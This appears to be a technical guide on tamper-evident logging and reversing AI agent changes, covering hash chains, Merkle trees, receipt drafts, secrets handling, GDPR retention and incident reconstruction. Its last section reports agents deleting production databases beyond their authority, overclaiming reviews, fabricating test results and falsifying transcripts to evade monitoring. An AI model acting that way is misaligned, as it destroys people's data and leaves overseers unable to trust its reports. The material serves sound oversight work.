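If somebody changes entry 2 to "Read an export file", an auditor who recalculates its hash gets, say, 71d8 instead of the stored 9c07. If they also replace the stored hash with 71d8, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash depends on 9c07. Deleting entry 2 causes the same mismatch.

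The culprit could also recalculate every later hash. The chain would then be consistent, but its final hash would no longer be e52b. An auditor would notice only by comparing it with a copy of e52b kept elsewhere. Signing each entry makes this harder, because the culprit would also need the private key. But *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) acknowledges that anyone who steals the key can edit the history and sign it again.

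A hash chain protects only the fields that are hashed. *AIVS*, a log format proposed by Stone (2026), hashes the tool's name and the time, among other fields, but not the tool's inputs or outputs. Somebody could change a logged command from "make clean-data" to "make test", and every hash and signature would still be correct. Stone lists completeness among the format's guarantees, but defines it as nobody having inserted or deleted entries, which is a matter of integrity.

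### Cutting off the end of the log

Removing the latest entries doesn't break a hash chain. If entry 3 is removed, the log ends at 9c07, and both remaining hashes are still correct. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) points out that the latest entry is usually the one an operator would most like to hide.

The harness can make this detectable by sending the number of entries and the latest hash to an outside service as an anchor. If the service holds "3 entries, e52b", a log with two entries is missing at least one. Farley warns that storing the anchor beside the log achieves little, because anyone who can delete the entries can delete the anchor too.

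Anchors also can't reveal the removal of entries that were both added and removed between two anchors. Suppose the harness sends one anchor at 15:45 and another at 16:00. The agent contacts the 12 customers at 15:47, and somebody removes the log entries for those contacts at 15:55. The 16:00 anchor then matches the shortened log. The harness can make such a removal detectable by sending an extra anchor between logging an irreversible call and running it.

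An operator could also keep two internally consistent chains and show them to different auditors. Msebenzi (2026), in *The evidence.\* Family*, notes that nobody who holds only one of the chains can detect this. Auditors have to compare the latest hashes they received, or the operator has to publish its latest hash where everyone sees the same one.

### Merkle trees

To check a hash chain, an auditor has to read every entry between two trusted hashes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate that proving one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data this way, while their prototype needed 3 KB.

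It uses a Merkle tree, which hashes each entry and then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly logging the certificates that identify websites, uses nearly the same structure. This tree has seven entries, like an example from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*:

```
               root
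             /      \
        H1234        H567
        /   \        /   \
     H12    H34    H56    H7
     / \    / \    / \
   H1  H2 H3  H4 H5  H6
```

H3 is the hash of entry 3, and H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 together. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 4, the log's operator sends the entry and three hashes: H3, H12 and H567. The auditor then works up the tree:

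1. Hash entry 4 to get H4.
2. Combine H3 and H4 to get H34.
3. Combine H12 and H34 to get H1234.
4. Combine H1234 and H567, and check that the result is the root the operator published.

A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to the end of the log. Suppose the auditor saved the root, H1234, when the log had four entries. The operator now sends H567. If combining the two gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Other log sizes can need more hashes, but a log of n entries never needs more than log₂(n), rounded up, plus 1, which is 28 for 80 million entries.

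These proofs help only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows nobody will check an entry can tamper with it undetected. An operator can also show different trees to different people, so auditors need to compare the roots they receive.

A company checking its own log can usually just read the whole chain. A Merkle tree is more useful when an outside auditor needs to check a few entries without seeing the others.

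### Proposed formats for signed receipts

In 2026, Farley, Sahu, Msebenzi and Stone each submitted a proposal for signed records of agent actions, or "receipts", to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. These proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards. The IETF's *Internet-Drafts* explains that anyone can write a draft and that drafts have "no formal status". The IETF's page for the June version of Farley's draft lists no intended status as a published IETF document.

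| Draft | What a receipt records | Limits for reversing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Farley | Whether a policy allowed a tool call | Excludes the arguments, and "allow" doesn't show that the tool ran |
| Sahu | The attempted action, its details and whether it succeeded | Recommends hashes instead of file contents and messages |
| Msebenzi | The action and its outcome, including blocked and failed attempts | Stores hashes of file contents, and the old version's hash is optional |
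| Stone | The tool, its inputs and its outputs | Allows shortened outputs, and the hash doesn't cover inputs or outputs |

None of these formats requires recording the names or old contents of the four files that "make clean-data" changed. A company that adopts one still needs to record which files changed and save their before-images. It can include each before-image's hash in the signed part of the receipt, so an investigator can tell whether anyone has altered the saved copy.

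The IETF does have a proposed standard for the outside service. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) describes a transparency service, designed for software supply chains, that adds signed statements to an append-only log and returns proof that they were included. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), another individual draft, adapts this design to agents.

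### Why the agent shouldn't have write access to the log

An agent that can write to the log's storage can destroy the log by accident. If the log is in the folder that "make clean-data" empties, the command deletes the log along with the exports. If the agent can also read the signing key, it could edit an entry to hide a mistake and then sign the log again.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two controls from NIST, the US standards agency. AC-5 separates duties so that no single party controls a whole process, and AU-9 protects audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion.

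The harness should send log entries to a service that accepts new entries but rejects edits and deletions. The agent's shell shouldn't have access to the service's credentials or the signing key. On a developer's computer, the harness and the agent's commands often run under the same user account, so the agent can change any log file that the harness can. Companies sometimes have to erase personal data from an append-only log, which needs a separate procedure.

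The agent also shouldn't be able to change what other systems record. For example, if its database account owns the customer table, the agent can switch the table's replica identity from FULL back to the default, and the change stream will stop including old values.

### Testing the log with known changes

Even if the agent can't access the log, the log will be incomplete if the harness fails to send an entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) found that earlier research mostly assumed that recorders capture events faithfully and completely. Pasquier and colleagues left completeness out of their CamFlow paper but noted that Linux's security hooks may miss some information flows.

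*ProvMark* (2019), a benchmark for provenance recorders, examines what they capture and warns that missing activity can make the records useless. For example, if a recorder ignores the local connections that programs use to exchange data, an attacker can communicate through them unnoticed.

A company can test its own log by having an agent make changes that are known in advance:

1. **Build a disposable environment** with a project folder, a small database, a test bucket and a fake mail server.
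2. **Write tasks with known changes.** Include awkward ones, such as a renamed file, a temporary file, a background job, TRUNCATE and a burst of 10,000 small edits.
3. **Save the state before and after each tool call,** using a program that is independent of the log. Comparing the two states gives the actual changes.
4. **Check the comparison against the task list.** Add temporary files by hand, because the comparison misses them.
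5. **Derive a change set from the log alone,** after allowing time for late entries.
6. **Match the two change sets** and calculate two scores for each kind of object.

The scores are:

recall = correctly logged changes ÷ actual changes

precision = correctly logged changes ÷ all logged changes

Low recall means that a repair will miss some of the damage. Low precision means that it may reverse somebody else's work.

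A correct entry may still lack the information needed for a repair. *Auditable Agents* (2026) therefore separates Action Coverage Rate, which measures whether actions appear in the record, from Record Fidelity, which measures whether the record is detailed enough to reconstruct them. A useful third score for reversal is the share of changes for which the log identifies a saved copy that matches the original state.

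### Scoring the customer merge

Suppose the company runs the customer merge as a test, with three versions of the log. All three contain the full arguments of every tool call, and a change counts as logged only if the log identifies the object that changed. File capture covers the whole project folder, database capture covers the customer table, and both attribute every change to the call that made it. Nobody else makes changes during the test.

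| Correctly logged | Tool calls only | With file capture | With file and database capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Database rows | 0 of 52 | 0 of 52 | 52 of 52 |
| Cloud settings | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Messages | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| **Total recall** | **14 of 70 (20%)** | **18 of 70 (26%)** | **70 of 70 (100%)** |
| **Precision** | **100%** | **100%** | **100%** |

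The total can be misleading because most of the changes are to database rows. A log that recorded database changes but not file changes would score 66 of 70, or 94%, while missing the three exports that have no other copy.

The perfect score in the last column also depends on when the test ends. If the bucket receives one file a day, the 7-day rule will go on to delete about 83 files early. If those deletions count as changes but are missing from the log, recall falls to 70 of 153, or 46%.

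Even with full recall, the company may be unable to restore everything. With PostgreSQL's default replica identity, recall would still be 100%, but the log would lack the old values.

Precision would fall in production if the agent shared a database account with the customer application and the log attributed all of that account's changes to the agent. By the next morning, the log could include the colleague's two edits and the new customer's row. Precision for database rows would then be 52 of 55, or 95%, and reversing all 55 changes would delete the new customer's row.

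Five files are also too few to show that file capture is reliable. A log that had a 45% chance of missing each file change, independently of the others, would still record all five in about 5% of tests (0.55⁵). With 300 varied changes, a log with a miss rate of only 1% would have about the same chance of recording them all. The 52 rows are weaker evidence than 52 separate changes would be, because they all came from one SQL call.

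### Reconciling records in production

A company can't save the state of all its production systems around every call, but it can compare records from different systems. A nightly program could check that:

- Every database, cloud or mail record labelled with an agent's run has an entry in the action log.
- Every successful change in the action log also appears in the affected system's own records.
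- Every intention has a result.
- The prior hash in each entry matches the hash that the previous entry for that object recorded after its change.

The last check can find changes that have no label. If the hash of config.yaml at the end of one entry differs from its hash at the start of the next, something changed the file in between. A colleague may have made the change, so the mismatch is a reason to investigate rather than proof that an agent entry is missing. Cloud logs can arrive late, so the program should also recheck the previous day's mismatches.

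Comparing records can't reveal a change that no system recorded. To look for these gaps, a test agent could edit a file, update a row, change a bucket's label and email an internal address every hour. It would raise an alarm if any of these actions didn't appear in the log within the expected delay. That way, if somebody turns off a recorder, the company can find out before it needs the missing records.

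When the harness can't write an entry, Msebenzi requires it to report the failure but lets each company decide whether the agent may continue. Stopping seems safer for calls that change something, and it is easy if the harness already logs each intended call before making it.

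## Handling secrets, personal data and retention periods in the log

To restore the 12 customer records that the agent deleted, the company needs the email addresses, phone numbers and loyalty points from those records. To restore config.yaml, it needs the whole file, including any password in it. So the log entries that are most useful for reversing changes are also the most harmful if they leak, and the law may require the company to delete some of them.

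### How secrets get into the log

| Part of the log | How a secret or personal detail could get there |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A developer pastes a database password into the request |
| Arguments | The agent's SQL includes a customer's email address |
| Command output | A program prints its settings, including an access key |
| Before-image | The old config.yaml contains a password, and the 52 old rows contain customers' details |

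Command output is especially hard to control because nobody knows in advance what a program will print. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Zhang, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and found 1,708 problems that could expose credentials in 520 of them (about 3%). Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of these problems, because harnesses feed whatever a program prints into the model's context. Zhang tested the skills with fake credentials, so these are possible leaks rather than thefts.

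Real secrets leak the same way. In *Security Issue* (2026), a bug report on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user describes asking an agent to help replace exposed credentials. The agent generated a new production secret in the shell, and the output went into the chat history and to the model's provider. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords.

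### Leaks from stored traces

In *An update on our recent security incident*, published in November 2026, Cursor reported that it had shared a storage bucket of agent traces with Fireworks, a company that trains and runs AI models. An attacker obtained the access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied data from the bucket. A few traces contained unredacted credentials. The attacker used these to get into other services, and eventually placed a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension where up to 5,000 users could have downloaded it.

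Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had credentials in those traces, so removing nearly all the secrets from a log may not be enough. The traces were mostly from 2025, and Cursor kept them for analysis and model training. If it had deleted them after six months, most would have been gone before the attack. David (2026) notes in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the data exposed through Fireworks also included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI.

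Attackers look for secrets in stored prompts. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* describes how a coding agent pushed a credential to a public repository. An outsider used the credential to download prompts stored by Together AI, a company that runs models, and then tested the secrets in them.

The security firm Dragos looked for such leaks. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains that the researchers put each fake secret in a single prompt to a single provider, so if anyone tried to use it, they knew where it had leaked. They found three breached providers. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, adds that thieves tried stolen AWS keys within hours, and argues that a provider's promise not to retain prompts doesn't protect them. McDaniel's employer sells tools for finding secrets, but the advice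 seems sound. A company that sends its traces to an outside platform should assume they could leak.

### What each remedy does to reversibility

| Remedy | What stays in the log | Can the company restore the old value? |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | A marker such as "[removed]" | No |
| Hashing | A fingerprint of the value | No, but it can check a copy from elsewhere |
| Tokenisation | A random token that stands for the value | Yes, while a separate vault holds the value |
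| Separate encrypted store | A reference to the saved copy | Yes, until the copy expires |
| Key destruction | Encrypted text | Yes, until someone destroys the key |

**Redaction** works well for traces and long-lived logs, which don't need to contain passwords, but it damages before-images. If the harness replaces the password in the saved config.yaml with "[removed]", the restored configuration won't work. The harness should redact an entry before writing it, because a later scan finds a secret only after the log has stored it and perhaps copied it elsewhere.

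Filters also miss sensitive data. Many search for text in a known format, such as an AWS key, and wouldn't recognise a password that looks like an ordinary word. They may not read images. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the screenshots came from more than 300 organisations and included billing records.

**Tokenisation** suits passwords. The saved config.yaml could contain a token such as "db-password" in place of the password, and the repair program would get the real password from the vault. This can be better than restoring the exact old file, because if the company changed the password after finding it in a log, the old one no longer works and the program should insert the current one.

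**A separate encrypted store** suits customer rows and files, which the company may have to restore exactly. The store keeps before-images for a few weeks, while the action log keeps references to them for much longer. The repair program needs to read the store, but the agent doesn't, and if it could, it might copy old passwords into its next prompt.

**Key destruction** effectively deletes data from storage that doesn't allow deletion. If the harness encrypts each customer's before-images with a different key, destroying a customer's key makes every copy of their before-images unreadable, including copies in backups. The company must keep the keys out of those backups, because restoring a backup that contains a destroyed key would also restore the key.

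A key for each customer doesn't help with files that hold many customers' data. The three exports might each contain thousands of customers' records, and destroying the key to an export would make all of its records unreadable. To remove one customer, the company would have to decrypt the saved export, delete that customer's lines and encrypt the file again.

### Deleting contents without breaking the hash chain

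If an entry in a hash chain contains customer 1187's old row and the company deletes the row from that entry, an auditor can no longer recalculate the entry's hash.

The minimal log entry avoids this by storing a hash of the old row instead of the row. But a plain hash can still reveal personal data, because anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Suppose somebody knows customer 1187's email address and phone number but not the status or loyalty points. With four possible statuses and points from 0 to 9,999, there are 4 × 10,000 = 40,000 possible rows, which an ordinary laptop could try in less than a second.

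A keyed hash prevents this. The harness picks a long random key *k* and calculates

c = HMAC(k, old row)

HMAC is a standard method for combining a secret key with a hash function. The result, *c*, is a commitment: it doesn't reveal the row, but the company can't later pass off a different row as the original. The process goes like this:

1. The harness saves the old row in the encrypted store and *k* in a separate key store.
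2. It puts *c* in the log entry. The hash chain covers *c*, but not the row or the key.
3. To check the saved row, an investigator recalculates *c* from the row and *k*.
4. To delete the data, the company destroys both the row and *k*.

After step 4, *c* remains in the log and every hash in the chain is still correct. Without the key, nobody can use *c* to test a guess about the row.

The harness should use a separate key for each customer and reuse it for all of that customer's entries. If every entry had a new key, the same row would give a different *c* each time, and the nightly comparison of hashes would always fail. The encryption needs its own key, which the company can destroy at the same time.

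Other fields can identify people. The object field contains "row 1187", and the SQL text may include an email address. The harness can move the exact arguments to the encrypted store, leave a commitment in the log, and refer to the customer by a random number. A table in the store would link that number to row 1187 until the company deletes the link.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, covers companies in the EU and many elsewhere that sell to people there. Article 5 lets a company keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose for holding it requires. Undoing mistakes is a reasonable purpose, since Article 32 lists the ability to restore personal data after an incident among its security measures. But undoing mistakes doesn't justify keeping before-images indefinitely.

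Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain situations, such as when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The exceptions cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and official tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. There is no exception for keeping data so that an agent's changes can be undone. A company in a dispute about the customer merge might be able to keep some before-images as evidence, but that reason would have to apply to each one it kept.

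The closest official guidance on append-only logs concerns blockchains. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) come from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a ledger that one organisation controls, but the EDPB suggests that its protective measures could be useful there too. Several points bear on an action log:

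- A company can't excuse a failure to comply by saying that deletion is technically impossible.
- The lifetime of the ledger isn't automatically an acceptable retention period.
- Encrypted data is still personal data. Destroying the key makes it unintelligible, unless the key has already leaked or someone breaks the encryption.
- Keyed hashes are personal data too, though after the company destroys the key, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original.
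- On a public blockchain, a plain hash generally doesn't protect personal data well enough.

The advice on hashes isn't entirely consistent. One passage recommends a keyed hash or commitment as proof that data existed, while a later one advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain at all. A company can manage its own log more easily because it controls every copy and can eventually delete old entries.

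### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has its own logging rules, but they apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for screening job applicants and some safety components in products such as medical devices. An agent that merges duplicate customer records probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or sell it under their own name | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
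| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployers, who use the system in their work | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the purposes of these logs as identifying risks and substantial modifications, and monitoring the system in use. The article doesn't require logs to record old values, so a log could comply and still be useless for reversing changes.

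The six months are a minimum, and both articles require a longer period if the system's purpose calls for it. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can override the minimum, as the European Commission's *Article 26* and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* show. But the GDPR has an exception for data that a company must keep by law, so it isn't obvious which rule applies when a customer asks a company to erase a four-month-old log entry. The company can mostly avoid the question by keeping customers' details in the short-lived store instead of the log.

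None of these duties applies yet. In amendments signed on 8 July 2026, the European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market by the relevant date generally must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The amendments also let the European Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products if other EU law protects people equally well. They leave the GDPR's rules on personal data in place.

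### A retention schedule for the customer merge

Before-images have to be kept longer than it takes somebody to notice the damage. Suppose the company looks back at its last 20 data mistakes. Staff noticed 17 within a week and 19 within 32 days, often while preparing the monthly accounts, but took five months to notice the last one. Keeping before-images for a week would have covered 17 of the mistakes, and keeping them for 45 days would have covered 19, with about two weeks to spare. To cover the last one, the company would have to keep every old customer row for more than five months.

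Suppose it chooses 45 days. For run 412, the schedule could be:

| Record | Sensitive contents | Keep for |
|---|---|---|
| Old versions of the 52 customer rows | Customers' details | 45 days |
| Old dedupe.py and config.yaml | Possibly passwords | 45 days |
| The three exports | Many customers' details | 45 days, or less if the originals were due for deletion sooner |
| Prompts, full arguments and command output | Almost anything | 45 days |
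| Text of the 12 messages | Names and account details | 45 days |
| The old retention rule, 90 days | None | 1 year, in the log |
| Log entries with references and commitments | Very little | 1 year |

The one-year retention period is a matter of judgement. It is long enough for most disputes, and it would satisfy the AI Act's six-month minimum if the company later used the same log for a high-risk system.

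When someone reports a problem with a run, the company should immediately stop the automatic deletion of that run's before-images. Otherwise, a mistake discovered on day 44 leaves one day for the repair before the images are deleted. The hold should cover only run 412 and end when the investigation does.

The company also has to check the systems that feed the store. If the old rows are only in Kafka, its default settings will delete them after a week, even if the schedule requires keeping them longer. The harness should copy the agent's 52 events into the encrypted store. Database backups may keep the same personal data for more than 45 days, so they need their own limit.

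A saved copy shouldn't outlast the original's planned deletion date. Suppose an agent sets a storage bucket to delete files after 7 days, but the company meant to keep them for 90. If the bucket has kept an old version of a deleted file, the company has 83 days to restore it, after which the file would have been deleted anyway.

### When a repair brings back erased data

Suppose the agent deletes customer 1187's row on Thursday, and on Friday she asks the company to erase her data. An employee searches the customer table, finds nothing and tells her that the company has no data about her. But her old row is still in the before-image store. On Monday, the repair program goes to reinsert the 12 deleted customers, confirms that row 1187 is still absent and restores it.

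The check can't tell whether the row was deleted by the agent or at the customer's request, because the row is absent either way. To avoid restoring data the customer asked to have erased, the company has to search the before-image store whenever it handles an erasure request. Destroying the customer's keys would make her old row unreadable, so the repair program couldn't restore it. Waiting for the copy to expire isn't good enough, because the store keeps copies for 45 days and the GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond to a request.

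Destroying the keys wouldn't remove her from the three exports or from a database backup, so the company also needs a list of erased customers. The repair program checks this list before it inserts a row, and erases the listed customers again after it restores a file. The list can contain just customer numbers and erasure dates. Each number has to stay on it until every copy of that customer's data made before the erasure has expired. If the company keeps backups for 90 days, that means at least 90 days after the erasure.

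Erasure can also be partial. Suppose customer 1042, one of the 40 merged customers, asks the company to delete his email address but keep his account. After the deletion, the row no longer matches the after-image, so the program passes the case to a person. That person should change the status from "merged" back to "trial" and leave the email address blank, because restoring the whole old row would bring the address back.

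## Reconstructing an incident: the agent's account against the records

The quickest way to find out what an agent did is to read its own account. After the customer merge, its last message might be, "I merged the duplicate customers, cleaned up the data folder and notified everyone affected. No data was lost." Published incidents and experiments suggest that an investigator should believe none of this without checking, though the message can still be useful.

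### A study of 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, for the paper that introduced the YoloFS filesystem. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

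Of the 290 reports, 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The impact analysis covers the other 207, which were 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated attacks. The percentages exclude reports where the answer was unknown.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How did the agent react? | 68% carried on as if nothing were wrong, 21% acknowledged the harm, 11% gave a false account |
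| When did the user notice? | 83% immediately, 10% later, 8% not at all |
| Could the user recover? | 31% easily, 29% with substantial effort, 40% not fully |

The 40% consists of 23% who lost everything affected and 17% who lost part of it. The false accounts included fake test results and invented recovery steps. In another report, an agent said "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

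These figures describe reports, not typical agent runs. People seldom post about an agent that deleted a file and put it back, and they can't post about damage they haven't noticed, so the 83% is probably too high. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, but we can't tell whether it was riskier than the other harnesses without knowing how many people used each one. Whether a loss counts as permanent also depends on what the user knew when posting, which can change within days.

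### Replit: a rollback that worked

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that, when questioned, the agent admitted running unauthorised commands and "panicking" in response to empty queries. According to Tom's Hardware, it also admitted destroying all the production data.

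The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was wrong, and Lemkin soon posted that "the rollback did work". LatestLY's copy of the post is dated 18 July, while an article in the AI Incident Database dates it to 19 July, perhaps because of time zones. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, so it isn't clear exactly how he restored the data.

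Better evidence was available at the time. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described rollback as including "any database changes". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The same article still repeats as fact that Lemkin could not roll back the changes.

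The agent's claim about rollback was easy to test by restoring the database to a separate copy, but its claim that it panicked can't be tested this way. A log could show the empty queries and the deletion that followed, but not whether the queries led to the deletion.

### Gemini CLI: files in an "unknown location"

A few days later, Google's Gemini CLI agent lost the files of Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at a security company. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page gives the date as 21 July. Slashdot reports that Gupta had asked the agent to move some coding experiments to a new folder.

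Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that the command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and ran a move command for each file. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* reports that these moves overwrote all but one of the files. Each file would have replaced the one before, as with the photo-sorting script in *ShellVis*.

Gupta posted the agent's explanation under the username anuraag2601, in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. The agent correctly suspected that it had failed to create the folder, but it concluded that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location" and added that it couldn't search outside the project folder. Anyone who believed this would have searched the disk for files that no longer existed. Using the computer during the search could also have overwritten whatever remained of the old contents.

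The evidence is weaker here than in the Replit case because nobody published an independent log of the moves, and Gupta's original post is no longer online. The overwriting is a good explanation of the loss, but only a record of each rename could confirm it.

### PocketOS: backups that seemed to be gone

On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives this date, which matches the account by PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

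The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume contained the production database. The agent deleted it with a single request, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the volume's backups were also gone and that the newest one he could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored that backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

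Railway then recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

| Statement | Who made it | Other evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a production volume using a token it had found | Crane | Railway published the same request | Confirmed |
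| The agent guessed that only staging would be affected | The agent, afterwards | None | Unknown |
| The newest recoverable backup was three months old | Crane | Railway recovered the data | Wrong |
| Nobody can limit what a Railway token gives access to | Crane | Railway lists narrower tokens, but admits that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious | Disputed |

Crane's mistake about the backups was understandable. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deleting a volume through the API was immediate and permanent. A company in this position should ask its provider specifically about disaster backups, which it may not be able to see.

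Early reports can also keep circulating after corrections appear. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, records "significant data loss". Anyone who counted incidents from that entry, or from Crane's first post, would wrongly include PocketOS among the companies that lost data permanently. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* was more cautious and noted that some details came from the chatbot itself.

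### Why agents misreport their own actions

A model's only evidence of what its actions did is the text its tools return. If "make clean-data" deletes three exports but prints nothing and exits with code 0, the model has no evidence of the deletion. Its statement that "no data was lost" may mean only that it received no error message.

The model may also have lost text it once had. When a session gets long, many harnesses compact the conversation by replacing earlier messages with a summary. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which users' instructions were lost from the model's context this way. Command output can be lost the same way, and the model then has to answer questions about the command from the summary.

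Asking an agent why it did something has a further problem, because the model writes the explanation after the event. It generates a plausible answer from the conversation, including the question, and has no separate record of how it chose the action. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) notes from earlier research that even the reasoning a model writes before it answers can differ from the process that produced the answer. The PocketOS agent's list of the rules it broke is therefore weak evidence about what caused the deletion.

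### Experiments on agents' reports

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems. They tested 12 models on five tasks, usually with 20 runs of each, and used the transcripts to identify which files the agents had read. They counted a file as read if an agent had read even one line of it.

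Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap. In the remaining 152 (19.6%), it admitted that the review was incomplete. The rate of misleading reports on incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The false claims also hid missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had read at least part of every file. Requiring agents to delegate work to sub-agents improved coverage, but for every model tested, at least 83% of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

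This experiment measured reading rather than changes, and Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding on purpose, so the rates don't apply to all agent work. But an investigator may well ask an agent to check whether anything else was affected. If the agent says it checked every table and found nothing, the transcript should show a query for each table.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied ordinary use instead, using 5,851 recorded sessions from developers working on their own projects. A typical session had 59 tool calls, and the final report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to only 9.4% of the calls. Reports that leave out so much could easily omit the 0.3% of all calls that looked irreversible, such as recursive deletions.

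When agents had departed from their original plans, their reports also tended to resemble those plans more closely. Some claims had no matching action. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported pushing changes to a remote server, but its log contained no such command. It is hard to say how common such claims are, because the model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to check them agreed poorly with their own judgements and usually erred in the agent's favour.

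Agents sometimes leave things they noticed earlier out of their final reports. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in projects where a program could load a planted file instead of the software module it needed. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents showed awareness of a risk somewhere in the transcript in 46 of those trials (74%), but mentioned the problem in their final report in only 13 (21%). In some of those 13 reports, the agent falsely denied that the code had run.

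Checking the disk afterwards wasn't reliable either. The planted code left a marker file, but GPT-5.6-luna deleted the marker in one trial and overwrote it in another. In a trial where the code never ran, an agent happened to save its own report under the marker's name. Separate filesystem logs showed what had happened.

Transcripts can be wrong too. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated a test in which agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. They had worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another. Although this case was extreme, it is a reason to compare a transcript with records that the agent can't change.

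### What an agent's account is good for

The agent's account can contain useful information that the records lack. Railway's records could show that somebody deleted a volume, but not that the agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch. That explanation, if correct, suggests where else to look, such as other places where the agent changed credentials or used the same token. The Gemini agent's explanation was wrong about the files but gave a good lead about the folder.

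Some agents also report damage promptly. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame': how an AI reported its mistake"; Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 confused a production database with a test one. Backups restored only part of the data, so an early warning was valuable.

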